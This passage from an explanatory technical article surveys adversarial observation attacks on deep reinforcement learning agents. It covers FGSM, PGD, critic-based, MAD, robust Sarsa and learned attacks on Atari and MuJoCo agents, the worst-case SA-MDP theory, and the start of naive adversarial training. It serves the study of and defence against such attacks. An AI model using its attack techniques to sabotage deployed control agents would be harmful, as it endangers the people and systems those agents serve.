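# Adversarial training for reinforcement learning agents: worst-case observations and training stability

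## Reinforcement learning when observations can be falsified

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control simulated robots and steer cars. Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a tiny, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output completely. An adversary can therefore make a competent agent fail by falsifying its observations, without changing its actual surroundings.

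The most direct defence is adversarial training, which shows the agent falsified observations while it learns, in the hope that it will learn to act well despite them. The method works reasonably well for image classifiers. With agents, it often slows learning or makes it fail, and the outcome depends heavily on when in training the falsified observations appear.

### Rewards, policies and value estimates

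At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. In Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions move one paddle, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action.

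The agent learns to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode (in Pong, one game). Algorithms usually discount this sum by multiplying each reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

The value function V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. An agent that had the best possible Q-function would only need to pick the action with the highest Q at every step. That function satisfies the Bellman equation,

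Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. In words, the worth of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action that follows.

### Two families of algorithm

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the Bellman equation to train a neural network called the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs one Q-value per action. During training, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

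Without further measures, training tends to be unstable, so DQN uses two devices to stabilise it. The replay buffer stores recent experience (a million frames in the 2013 version), and the algorithm trains on random draws from it. Successive frames look much alike, and drawing at random breaks up this correlation and averages over many past behaviours. The target network, added in later versions, is a second copy of the Q-network that computes the targets. Its weights stay fixed between periodic updates so that the targets don't move every time the Q-network's weights change.

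DQN has to compare all available actions, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any torque. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that even with only three settings per joint, a seven-jointed arm has 2,187 possible actions. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The actor outputs an action, the critic estimates its Q-value, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. Methods that use this division are called actor-critic methods. DDPG keeps DQN's replay buffer and uses target networks that are updated slowly towards the networks in training. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their environments.

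Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the other actor-critic method that matters here. It has no replay buffer. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, learns from it and then collects a fresh batch. Its critic estimates V, and from V the algorithm works out the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The update then maximises the average of

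min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and c is a small constant. The clipping removes any gain from pushing ρ outside the interval between 1 − c and 1 + c, so a single batch has little incentive to drag the policy far from where it was.

### The test tasks

Nearly all the experiments use Atari games or simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Atari agents receive pixels and choose among a handful of joystick actions. The MuJoCo agents receive a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities (17 of them for the two-legged Walker2d, 376 for Humanoid) and set the torques at the joints. The walking tasks mainly reward moving forward without falling.

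A score in either family is normally the undiscounted return, averaged over many episodes. Pong scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21, when it wins every point. Most other tasks have no such obvious scale. A score of 1,000 is perfect for balancing the simulated Inverted Pendulum but poor for Hopper, a one-legged robot with which a good agent can score over 3,000. Scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with others on the same task. Comparisons often use the natural return, which the agent earns without interference, and the robust return, which it earns under a stated attack. Scores also depend heavily on luck. The same algorithm with the same settings can produce a good agent in one training run and a bad one in the next, so results from many runs are more reliable than those from a single agent.

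### What the adversary may change

So far the observation and the state have been the same, but they can differ once someone can falsify observations. The true state s is the environment's actual condition, and the observation is what the agent receives. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a car that plans its route from GPS. If the coordinates are slightly off, the car may turn too early and hit a wall, because it chose its action for the wrong location. The paper formalizes this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on the falsified observation while the environment evolves from the true state.

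An adversary might instead change the dynamics (how the environment responds), for instance by making nearby cars behave differently as the agent changes lanes. It might amplify or reverse the agent's actions, or tamper with the rewards during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics alters what happens next whatever the agent decides. A defence against observation attacks can therefore concentrate on keeping the agent's decisions steady. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, describes observation attacks as among the most studied.

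An adversary with no limits could black out the screen, so experiments set a perturbation budget, ε. The adversary can usually change each component of the observation by at most ε in either direction. The set of allowed observations is called an ℓ∞ ball, which is a box centred on the true observation. For Atari, the usual budget is 1/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is one grey level in an 8-bit image, which is too small a change for a viewer to notice.

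### Finding the damaging change

Within that box the adversary looks for the observation that does most harm. The quickest method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who worked on image classifiers. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the classifier's loss L, its measure of error, responds to each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

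x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the box, the method moves the offending component back to the edge:

x(t+1) = clip to the box [ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L at x(t)) ].

A made-up observation with two components shows how PGD's extra steps can find a stronger attack than FGSM. The observation starts at (0, 0) with a budget of 0.1 per component, and the loss is 2x₁ + x₂ − 30x₁x₂. The gradient at the start is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both components to 0.1. The loss there is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, the same as before the attack. PGD with α = 0.05 first moves to (0.05, 0.05), where the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so its second step raises x₁ and lowers x₂. After four steps PGD reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.4, the highest value in the box.

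Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of changing each pixel by as little as one grey level to the number of inputs. If the output is roughly linear in n inputs with weights of average size m, FGSM with budget ε can shift it by ε · m · n. A DQN has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. With weights of 0.01, for example, a budget of 1/255 shifts the output by about 1.1, which could easily reverse the order of two actions with similar Q-values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the output by less than 0.01.

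To use these methods on an agent, the adversary needs a loss, but a frame of Pong has no labelled correct action from which to compute one. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the trained agent's preferred action as correct and pushed the network away from it. They attacked agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most susceptible.

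Their study was one of four such studies in the first five months of 2017. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had already attacked a DQN while it was still learning Pong, computing the perturbations on a replica because it assumed no access to the real network. The other two studied when to attack. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), the adversary acted only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another. It did as much damage as a constant attack while using a quarter as many perturbations. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) used the value function to time attacks for when the agent was close to scoring. About 120 perturbations per game timed this way hurt a Pong agent far more than 125 at regular intervals.

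Stronger attacks made the picture starker. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary agents, with no defence of any kind, and measured them with and without an adversary:

| Task | Algorithm | Budget ε | Natural return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 1/255 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 1/255 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 |
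| Walker2d | PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 |

The Atari figures are for ten-step PGD, and the MuJoCo figures are for the most damaging of five attacks, with the budget applied to normalised observations. The attack made a Pong agent that had won every point lose every point in all fifty test games, although no pixel changed by more than one grey level. Random perturbations within the same budget had little effect on the simulated robots, with Hopper still scoring 2,915 and Walker2d 4,480. An agent's resistance to random noise is therefore poor evidence that it can resist an adversary.

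### From classifiers to agents

For image classifiers the remedy follows from the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max over δ in the box of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of image x and δ the perturbation. For each batch of images, an inner search (PGD, in their case) looks for the perturbation that the current network handles worst. An outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, still with their original labels. The search starts afresh for every batch, since the network's weak points shift as it learns.

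Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM as the inner search and half of the loss on clean images. Their network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked digits. Mądry and colleagues used the stronger inner search and kept accuracy above 89% on digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but reached only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images.

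Adversarial training of an image classifier depends on labels. A picture of a 3 is still a picture of a 3 after the perturbation, so the trainer knows the right answer for the falsified image. The set of images also stays the same however badly the network performs. A reinforcement learning agent has neither a correct action labeled for each frame nor a fixed set of frames. It learns only from rewards, which may arrive thousands of steps after the actions that earned them.

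The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. Mnih and colleagues noted that even in ordinary training, if the action that looks best is to move left, the samples come mostly from the left of the screen, and this feedback can leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make it diverge. An adversary makes the problem worse. A half-trained Pong agent that misses the ball because of falsified frames wins few points, so it has little experience from which to learn how to win them.

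Unlike a classifier, whose labels are fixed, DQN and DDPG learn from targets that their own networks help to compute, and PPO evaluates its actions using its own critic. If a falsified observation corrupts the estimate for one state, the error enters the target for the state before it and can spread further back from there.

In the earliest attempt at retraining, Kos and Song took an agent that already played Pong well and continued training it with FGSM perturbations in every frame. The agent recovered, and it also withstood perturbations larger than those it had trained on. But Pong is one of the easiest Atari games, and FGSM is a weak attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested naive adversarial training on harder tasks with stronger attacks, it mostly failed.

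## The worst-case objective and the attacks that approximate it

A falsified observation can do harm long after the agent has acted on it, so a measure of the damage has to cover the whole episode. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues provides such a measure. It extends an ordinary decision process with a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. In nearly all experiments, B(s) is a box whose size is set by the budget ε. The adversary ν picks one observation, ν(s), from B(s), and the agent draws its action from its policy at that observation, π(a | ν(s)).

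Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and follows a fixed rule. FGSM and PGD meet this condition when they attack a trained agent, because they work from the current observation and a network with fixed weights. During training the weights change, so the theory describes the agent and adversary only at a single moment.

If V(s; π, ν) is the return that policy π earns from s while ν falsifies its observations, the objective is

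maximise over π: [ min over ν of V(s; π, ν) ].

The agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the most damaging response to it. If the policy is random, the adversary can use the probability of each action, but it cannot know which action the agent will take next.

For a fixed policy, the inner problem has a clean solution. The worst-case value W(s) satisfies its own Bellman equation,

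W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · average of [ r + γ · W(s′) ],

where the average covers the rewards and next states that follow when the agent takes action a in the true state s. The falsified observation ŝ appears only inside π, since it can affect the agent's choice but nothing else.

One can find W by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues proved that this operation is a contraction, meaning that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single answer. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. Their proof treats the adversary as a reinforcement learner whose actions are the observations it may show and whose reward is the negative of the agent's. A worst adversary therefore exists for every policy, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

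The contraction result gives a fixed policy's worst-case value but no procedure for finding a better policy, and the worst adversary usually changes when the policy does.

### Three states and no best policy

A small example from the same paper shows that the outer problem is harder than it looks. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, stay and move. Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S1 and for each step it stays in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

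Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If an adversary shows the agent S2 when it is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, the agent takes the wrong action in every state and never earns any reward.

| Policy, under its worst adversary | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
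| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing agent ignores its observations, so falsifying them has no effect. A deterministic agent can be immune in the same way only if it always stays or always moves. Every other deterministic policy stays on some observations and moves on others, so the adversary can trigger the wrong action every time, and the policy earns 0. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-tossing agent from all three states. This could not happen in an ordinary decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

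An agent that moves one time in ten, whatever it observes, does better than the coin-flip policy, earning about 61, 66 and 63. But no policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must always stay when it observes S2. The adversary can then show S2 whenever the true state is S1, and the agent will stay in S1 forever and earn nothing, while the coin-flip policy would earn 50 there.

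In practice, training still has a target because it maximises an average over starting states. But maximising that average means trading some states off against others, and the best policy depends on where episodes begin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably does not suit the SA-MDP, and suggested looking for other definitions or for policies that use the history of observations.

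### If the best action never changes

The adversary in this example can disguise any state as any other, which an adversary limited to changing each pixel by one grey level cannot do. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) builds this intuition into a modified model, the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). It replaces B(s) with a smaller set B*(s), which contains only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. The optimal action is determined by Q*, the best possible Q-function of the ordinary problem, rather than by what the agent has learned.

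With this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy also solves the robust problem. It takes the same action at every observation in B*(s), so the adversary cannot lower its return, and no other policy can do better under attack because none does better even without one. In the three-state example, the restricted adversary could still swap S2 and S3, where staying is best, but it could no longer disguise S1, so the ordinary optimal policy would keep its value of 100.

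Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, take the model to mean that robustness and ordinary performance are aligned in principle "in most practical tasks". This is plausible for Atari games with small budgets. Moving the ball in Pong changes the affected pixels by far more than a budget of one grey level, so a falsified frame still shows where the ball is. An agent that misreads the frame has a flaw in its network that better training could in principle remove. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, trained Pong agents that win nearly every point even at a budget of 25 grey levels, which would be impossible if perturbations of that size hid the ball.

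The assumption is much less plausible for sensors that report a few numbers. For the car that steers by GPS, the false position is a real place where it may need to turn, while at its true position it should drive straight on. Training on single readings can't fix this, because a single reading isn't enough to tell the true position. Simulated robots resemble the car more than Pong, since most readings inside the box are also possible states of the robot. The best torque usually varies smoothly with these numbers, so almost any change to them alters the best action at least a little. Taken literally, the ISA-MDP would therefore allow the adversary almost no changes.

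The size of the perturbation budget also matters. For Reacher, a simulated arm that must touch a target, Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations of 1.5 on normalised observations, where 1 typically means one standard deviation. A shift that large could easily make the target appear somewhere else, so some loss of performance under attack is probably unavoidable.

B*(s) is also hard to compute in practice because it requires Q*, which the agent is still trying to learn. Experiments therefore use the ordinary box without checking whether every perturbation in it satisfies the condition. The ISA-MDP gives good reason to think that an agent can resist small changes to an image without sacrificing performance. The argument is weaker for robots, and training may not find a shared optimum even when one exists.

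### From the exact minimum to a usable attack

Computing the exact worst case is infeasible for any agent of realistic size. Even if the adversary could change each of DQN's 28,224 inputs by only −1, 0 or +1 grey level, the number of possible observations for a single state would have more than 13,000 digits. The calculation would have to check all of them for every state, and it would require full knowledge of how the environment behaves.

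Practical attacks simplify the Bellman equation above. If Q_W(s, a) stands for the return after taking action a in s with the worst adversary active from then on, the adversary's task at each step is to

minimise over ŝ in B(s): Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · Q_W(s, a).

Because Q_W is unknown, an attack uses some other measure of how bad an action is, and it takes a few gradient steps instead of searching the whole box. The measure may be misleading, or the search may stop at an observation that is far from the worst one. Either way, the agent looks safer than it is, so its return under any particular attack is an upper bound on its true worst-case return.

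### The critic-based attack

DDPG agents have an obvious substitute, the critic that estimated Q during training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used it to steer agents towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Huang and colleagues' earlier method only pushed agents away from their preferred action, which may leave them with one nearly as good. The new attack did more damage than the older one on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

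To find the harmful direction, Pattanaik and colleagues computed the gradient of Q(s, π(s)) with respect to s. They then tried a number of points along that direction and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. Zhang and colleagues noticed an error in the gradient. The state appears in Q(s, π(s)) twice, once as the place where the agent is and once as what the agent observes. The adversary can change only the second. The corrected attack holds the true state s fixed and takes K steps of the form

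ŝ(k+1) = clip to the box [ ŝ(k) − η · sign(gradient over ŝ of Q(s, π(ŝ)) at ŝ(k)) ],

where η is the step size.

The uncorrected attack can raise the value it is meant to lower, as in this made-up example of a robot on a line. The robot's position is s, its action a is how hard it pushes, and Q(s, a) = 5s + a. Its policy is π(ŝ) = −2ŝ, where ŝ is the position it observes, so it pushes less the further right it appears to be. The robot is at 0 and the budget is 0.1. The corrected attack minimises Q(0, π(ŝ)) = −2ŝ, so it shows the robot at +0.1, and the value drops from 0 to −0.2. The uncorrected attack follows the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = 5ŝ − 2ŝ = 3ŝ, so it shows the robot at −0.1, which makes the robot push harder and raises the value to +0.2. Pattanaik and colleagues' final check would reject that observation, but all the other candidates lie in the same wrong direction.

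The same confusion affects attacks on PPO, whose critic estimates V and not Q. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack for these agents to look for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). A low V(ŝ) means that ŝ would be a bad state to be in, but the agent is still in s, so the attack does harm only if the action that suits ŝ is bad in s. For example, a driver shown a picture of a wreck ahead will brake, which is often harmless. In the robot example, V(ŝ) is also 3ŝ, so minimising it helps the robot.

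The attack was correspondingly weak against ordinary PPO agents. The Walker2d agent scored 4,589 under it, compared with 4,620 without an attack, and random perturbations of the same size lowered the score further, to 4,480. The Humanoid agent scored slightly higher under the attack than without it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used this attack to generate the falsified observations for their adversarially trained PPO agents, so the failure of those agents is little evidence about training against an effective adversary.

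The corrected attack computes K gradients through the policy and the critic for every observation, which takes little compute for the small networks that control simulated robots. But the attack still depends on the critic, and the gradient is useless if the critic learned its values badly or if its output is flat around the current action. Pattanaik and colleagues assumed a well-trained agent with nearly optimal Q-values. This is reasonable when testing a finished agent but false in the first steps of training, when the critic's estimates are close to arbitrary. The agent also doesn't use the critic after training, so two agents that behave identically can appear to differ in robustness only because their critics differ.

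### Attacks that need no critic from training

To avoid this dependence, Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks of their own. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack ignores value altogether and looks for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance matrix Σ, it tries to

maximise over ŝ in the box: (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

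If the components of the action vary independently, this is the sum of their squared changes, each divided by that component's variance. A change therefore counts for more at a joint where the agent's actions normally vary little. For DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, the attack leaves out Σ. The rationale for the attack is a bound on how much return an agent can lose, which depends on how much its policy changes within the box.

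An ordinary gradient search that starts at ŝ = s cannot move, because the change in behaviour is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is also zero. MAD therefore adds random noise to each step, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The attack needs only the policy network, and ten steps were enough when Zhang and colleagues solved the same maximisation during training.

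MAD's weakness is that a large change in behaviour is not necessarily harmful. A walking robot may swing its leg very differently and still walk. The attack cut Humanoid's score from 5,271 to 1,140 but left Walker2d at 4,469, barely below its undisturbed score.

The robust Sarsa (RS) attack goes back to value but learns its own critic. Sarsa is an old algorithm, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action from which it learns, and it estimates the Q-function of whatever policy is currently acting. The attacker runs the finished agent, records what happens and trains a new Q-network to minimise

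Σ [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]².

The first sum makes the network consistent with the observed rewards. The second, weighted by λ, penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the network may assign falsely low values to some actions, and the attack would steer the agent towards them even though they do no real harm. The attacker then uses the new network in the corrected critic-based attack.

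The penalty often makes a large difference. A DDPG agent balancing the Inverted Pendulum kept a perfect score of 1,000 under attack without the penalty, but fell to 92 with it. For PPO on Hopper, the scores were 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, the score was lower without the penalty (716) than with it (1,036). The 716 came from a supplementary test by Zhang and colleagues, and is lower than the 884 they reported as the lowest score from their five main attacks on the same agent.

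RS requires more data and computation than MAD because the attacker must collect fresh experience and train a new network for every agent, usually several times with different values of λ. The attacker can also combine RS with MAD in a weighted sum of their objectives, which produced the lowest score on Hopper, 734.

RS has a limitation that better training of its network would not remove. The network learns from episodes without an adversary, so it estimates what an action is worth if the attack stops after the current step, whereas the true Q_W is the value if the attack continues. RS will therefore underrate an observation that does little immediate damage but leaves the agent slightly off balance, so that the next perturbed observation could make it fall.

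Li and colleagues ran several attacks on agents trained by ordinary policy optimisation, including some by adversaries that are trained with reinforcement learning and can therefore plan ahead. The last column gives the lower of the two scores under these adversaries.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 |
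| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −3,107 |

The Walker2d agent would have seemed almost immune if the evaluation had stopped at the critic-based attack. RS reveals most of that agent's vulnerability, but on Hopper it still leaves the agent with nearly ten times the return that the strongest adversary does. The attacks also rank differently across environments, with MAD doing more damage than RS on HalfCheetah. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) similarly notes that defences built around the early attacks turned out not to be robust enough against stronger ones.

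### Scoring attacks with a target network

The attacks so far mostly serve to test finished agents. An attack used in training has to run millions of times, so it must be fast. Wu and Vorobeychik designed one for DQN that makes use of its target network. Their adversary tries to

minimise over δ in the box: Σ over a of π(a | s + δ) · Q_target(s, a),

where π(a | s + δ) is 1 for the action that the current Q-network prefers at the falsified observation and 0 for all others. This is the adversary's task from the SA-MDP with Q_target in place of Q_W. The current network determines what the agent will do, and the target network estimates what that would cost in the true state.

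The usual PGD attack on DQN is designed only to move the agent off its preferred action. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 2. PGD may only push the agent to the second action, a loss of 0.1, while the new objective favours the third, a loss of 8.

Because π jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient. Wu and Vorobeychik replace it with the softmax function, which changes smoothly and gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. They then pick a random starting point in the box, take a single signed gradient step as in FGSM and clip the result back into the box. Their step size is 0.375. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is larger than the width of the box even at a budget of 25/255, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient ends up at the edge of its range. For those pixels, the random start affects the result only by changing where the gradient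 is computed.

One gradient computation per observation is about the least an attack can require. The method saves more time by storing each perturbation in the replay buffer with its experience and reusing it. However, a stored perturbation targets an older version of the network. Wu and Vorobeychik limit this problem by using a buffer of 50,000 entries, where a comparable method used 200,000.

The softmax only roughly approximates the agent's actual choice. If two actions have Q-values of 10.0 and 10.1, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 47% and 53%, but the agent takes the second one every time. The target network is also a delayed copy of the network under attack, so the two share most of their errors. Early in training, neither network's Q-values reliably show which actions are bad, so the adversary's perturbations are little better than large random ones.

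Single-step gradient attacks can also fail because of obfuscated gradients. Some of the agents in this study, trained with a different method, had gradients close to zero almost everywhere. A single gradient step finds nothing in such a network, although damaging observations may well exist. For testing, Wu and Vorobeychik therefore also tried 1,000 random starts per observation and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value. This was often the strongest attack on agents with obfuscated gradients, while PGD with 30 steps was typically stronger on the others, so testing needed both.

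### Recent attacks: where to spend the budget, and when

The newest attacks try to fix two shortcomings of the gradient methods, which treat all parts of an observation alike and look only one step ahead. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address both with an attack called STAR. It multiplies the usual signed gradient by a mask,

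perturbation = ε · [ β · M + (1 − β) · (1 − M) ] · sign(gradient),

where M is 1 for the components of the observation that matter most and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.9, for example, important components change by 0.9ε and the others by 0.1ε. The attacker trains the mask by reinforcement learning to reduce the victim's long-run return, with extra terms intended to drive the victim into a wider range of states.

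In a demonstration with a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting hazards, perturbing all components of its observation equally caused only small detours. Concentrating the same budget on what the robot sensed in front of it sent it into the hazards, and it never reached the goal. If the budget limits the total size of the perturbation, leaving one component unchanged allows a larger change to another. Under the ℓ∞ box that most of the experiments above use, each component has its own limit, so leaving one unchanged only makes the attack less conspicuous.

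The theory behind STAR does not support the method, so any support must come from its experiments. The paper's conditions for a successful attack depend on a sum, over all actions, of the difference between the attacked and the original action probabilities. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is always zero. The supposedly necessary condition is therefore always true, and the sufficient one can hold only if the attack leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every state the agent visits.

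*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAT, an attack that uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate each perturbation from the preceding states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes histories of several lengths at once. A second component estimates each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more damage it does than the average one, and steers the transformer towards those with high advantage. The attacker first needs a collection of attacked episodes to train on, which may come from crude methods such as random noise or FGSM. After training, the transformer produces each perturbation in one pass.

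In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall, an ordinary DQN agent scored 356. FGSM cut this to 34 and AAT to 6.6, about the same as a rival learned attack at 6.4. AAT cut a PPO agent's score from 427 to 6.9, while the next-best attack cut it to 34. The gap between AAT and FGSM was widest when the attacker had no access to the agent's internals and had to develop the attack on a substitute. In that setting, the PPO agent scored 130 under FGSM and 20 under AAT. Overall, He and colleagues report an improvement of about 3% over earlier learned attacks.

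In an SA-MDP, if the agent has no memory and the adversary sees the full state, there is a worst-case adversary that also has no memory, so correlating perturbations over time cannot make the exact worst case any worse. In that setting, any advantage AAT has over FGSM must come from weighing long-term consequences or from a better search. History itself can help the attacker when the attacker has incomplete information or when the agent remembers past observations.

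Some attacks require no knowledge of the policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* cites 2023 work which found that agents with state-of-the-art defences remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the agent's policy. An agent that resists the gradient attacks used in its training can therefore still fail against attacks much less tailored to it.

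For testing an agent, a stronger attack is always better because it brings the measured return closer to the true worst case. For training, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along an episode, so too strong an attack can make the task practically unsolvable and leave the agent with no useful reward signal, while too weak an attack produces little robustness.

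## Mixing perturbed observations into the agent's experience

There are two main ways to make an agent robust, according to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026): add perturbed samples to the data it collects, or add a robustness term to its learning objective. Naive adversarial training is the simplest version of the first. It leaves the learning algorithm alone and falsifies some of the agent's observations while it learns. Each step goes as follows:

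1. The environment is in true state s. With probability p, the adversary computes a falsified observation ŝ using the agent's current network. Otherwise the agent observes s.
2. The agent chooses an action a based on what it observes.
3. The environment responds to a from the true state, pays the true reward r and moves to s′.
4. The algorithm stores the transition (observation, action, reward, next observation).
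5. The algorithm updates the network exactly as it would in ordinary training.

With p = 0 this is ordinary training, and with p = 1 the agent never receives a true observation.

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues tried an early version of this method on simulated robots in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017). They used a forerunner of PPO and perturbed each time step with a fixed probability, in the direction that made the robot's actions larger. The agents converged only if perturbations were rare at first and became more frequent later, and results varied so much between runs that they trained 15 agents of each kind and kept the best. They left out their results for falsified observations, so the gains they reported concern changes to the robot's true state and its physics.

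### Which observation to store

In step 4, the trainer can store either the falsified observation or the true one, since both are available in a simulator. In a real attack, only the falsified observation would be available.

In a hypothetical Pong frame, the ball is heading above the paddle, so moving up is worth 1 and moving down is worth −1. The adversary alters the frame so that the network's estimated value is 1.2 for "down" and 0.9 for "up", and the agent moves down and loses the point.

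If the algorithm stores the falsified frame, the update pulls Q(ŝ, down) from 1.2 towards −1. After enough such losses the agent will move up when it sees ŝ, which is the aim of adversarial training. If the algorithm stores the true frame, the update pulls Q(s, down) towards −1, where it probably was already, and the estimate at ŝ changes only as far as the network generalises from s. For DQN, an adversary whose falsified frames never reach the buffer therefore does little more than change how the agent explores, and the algorithm still targets the ordinary Q-function.

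Storing falsified frames distorts the target for the preceding transition. That transition has ŝ as its next observation, so its target is r + γ · max Q(ŝ, a′) = r + 1.2γ. The correct target is r − γ, because the agent is about to be fooled and lose the point. Until the network has learned the true values at ŝ, the preceding state looks much better than it is.

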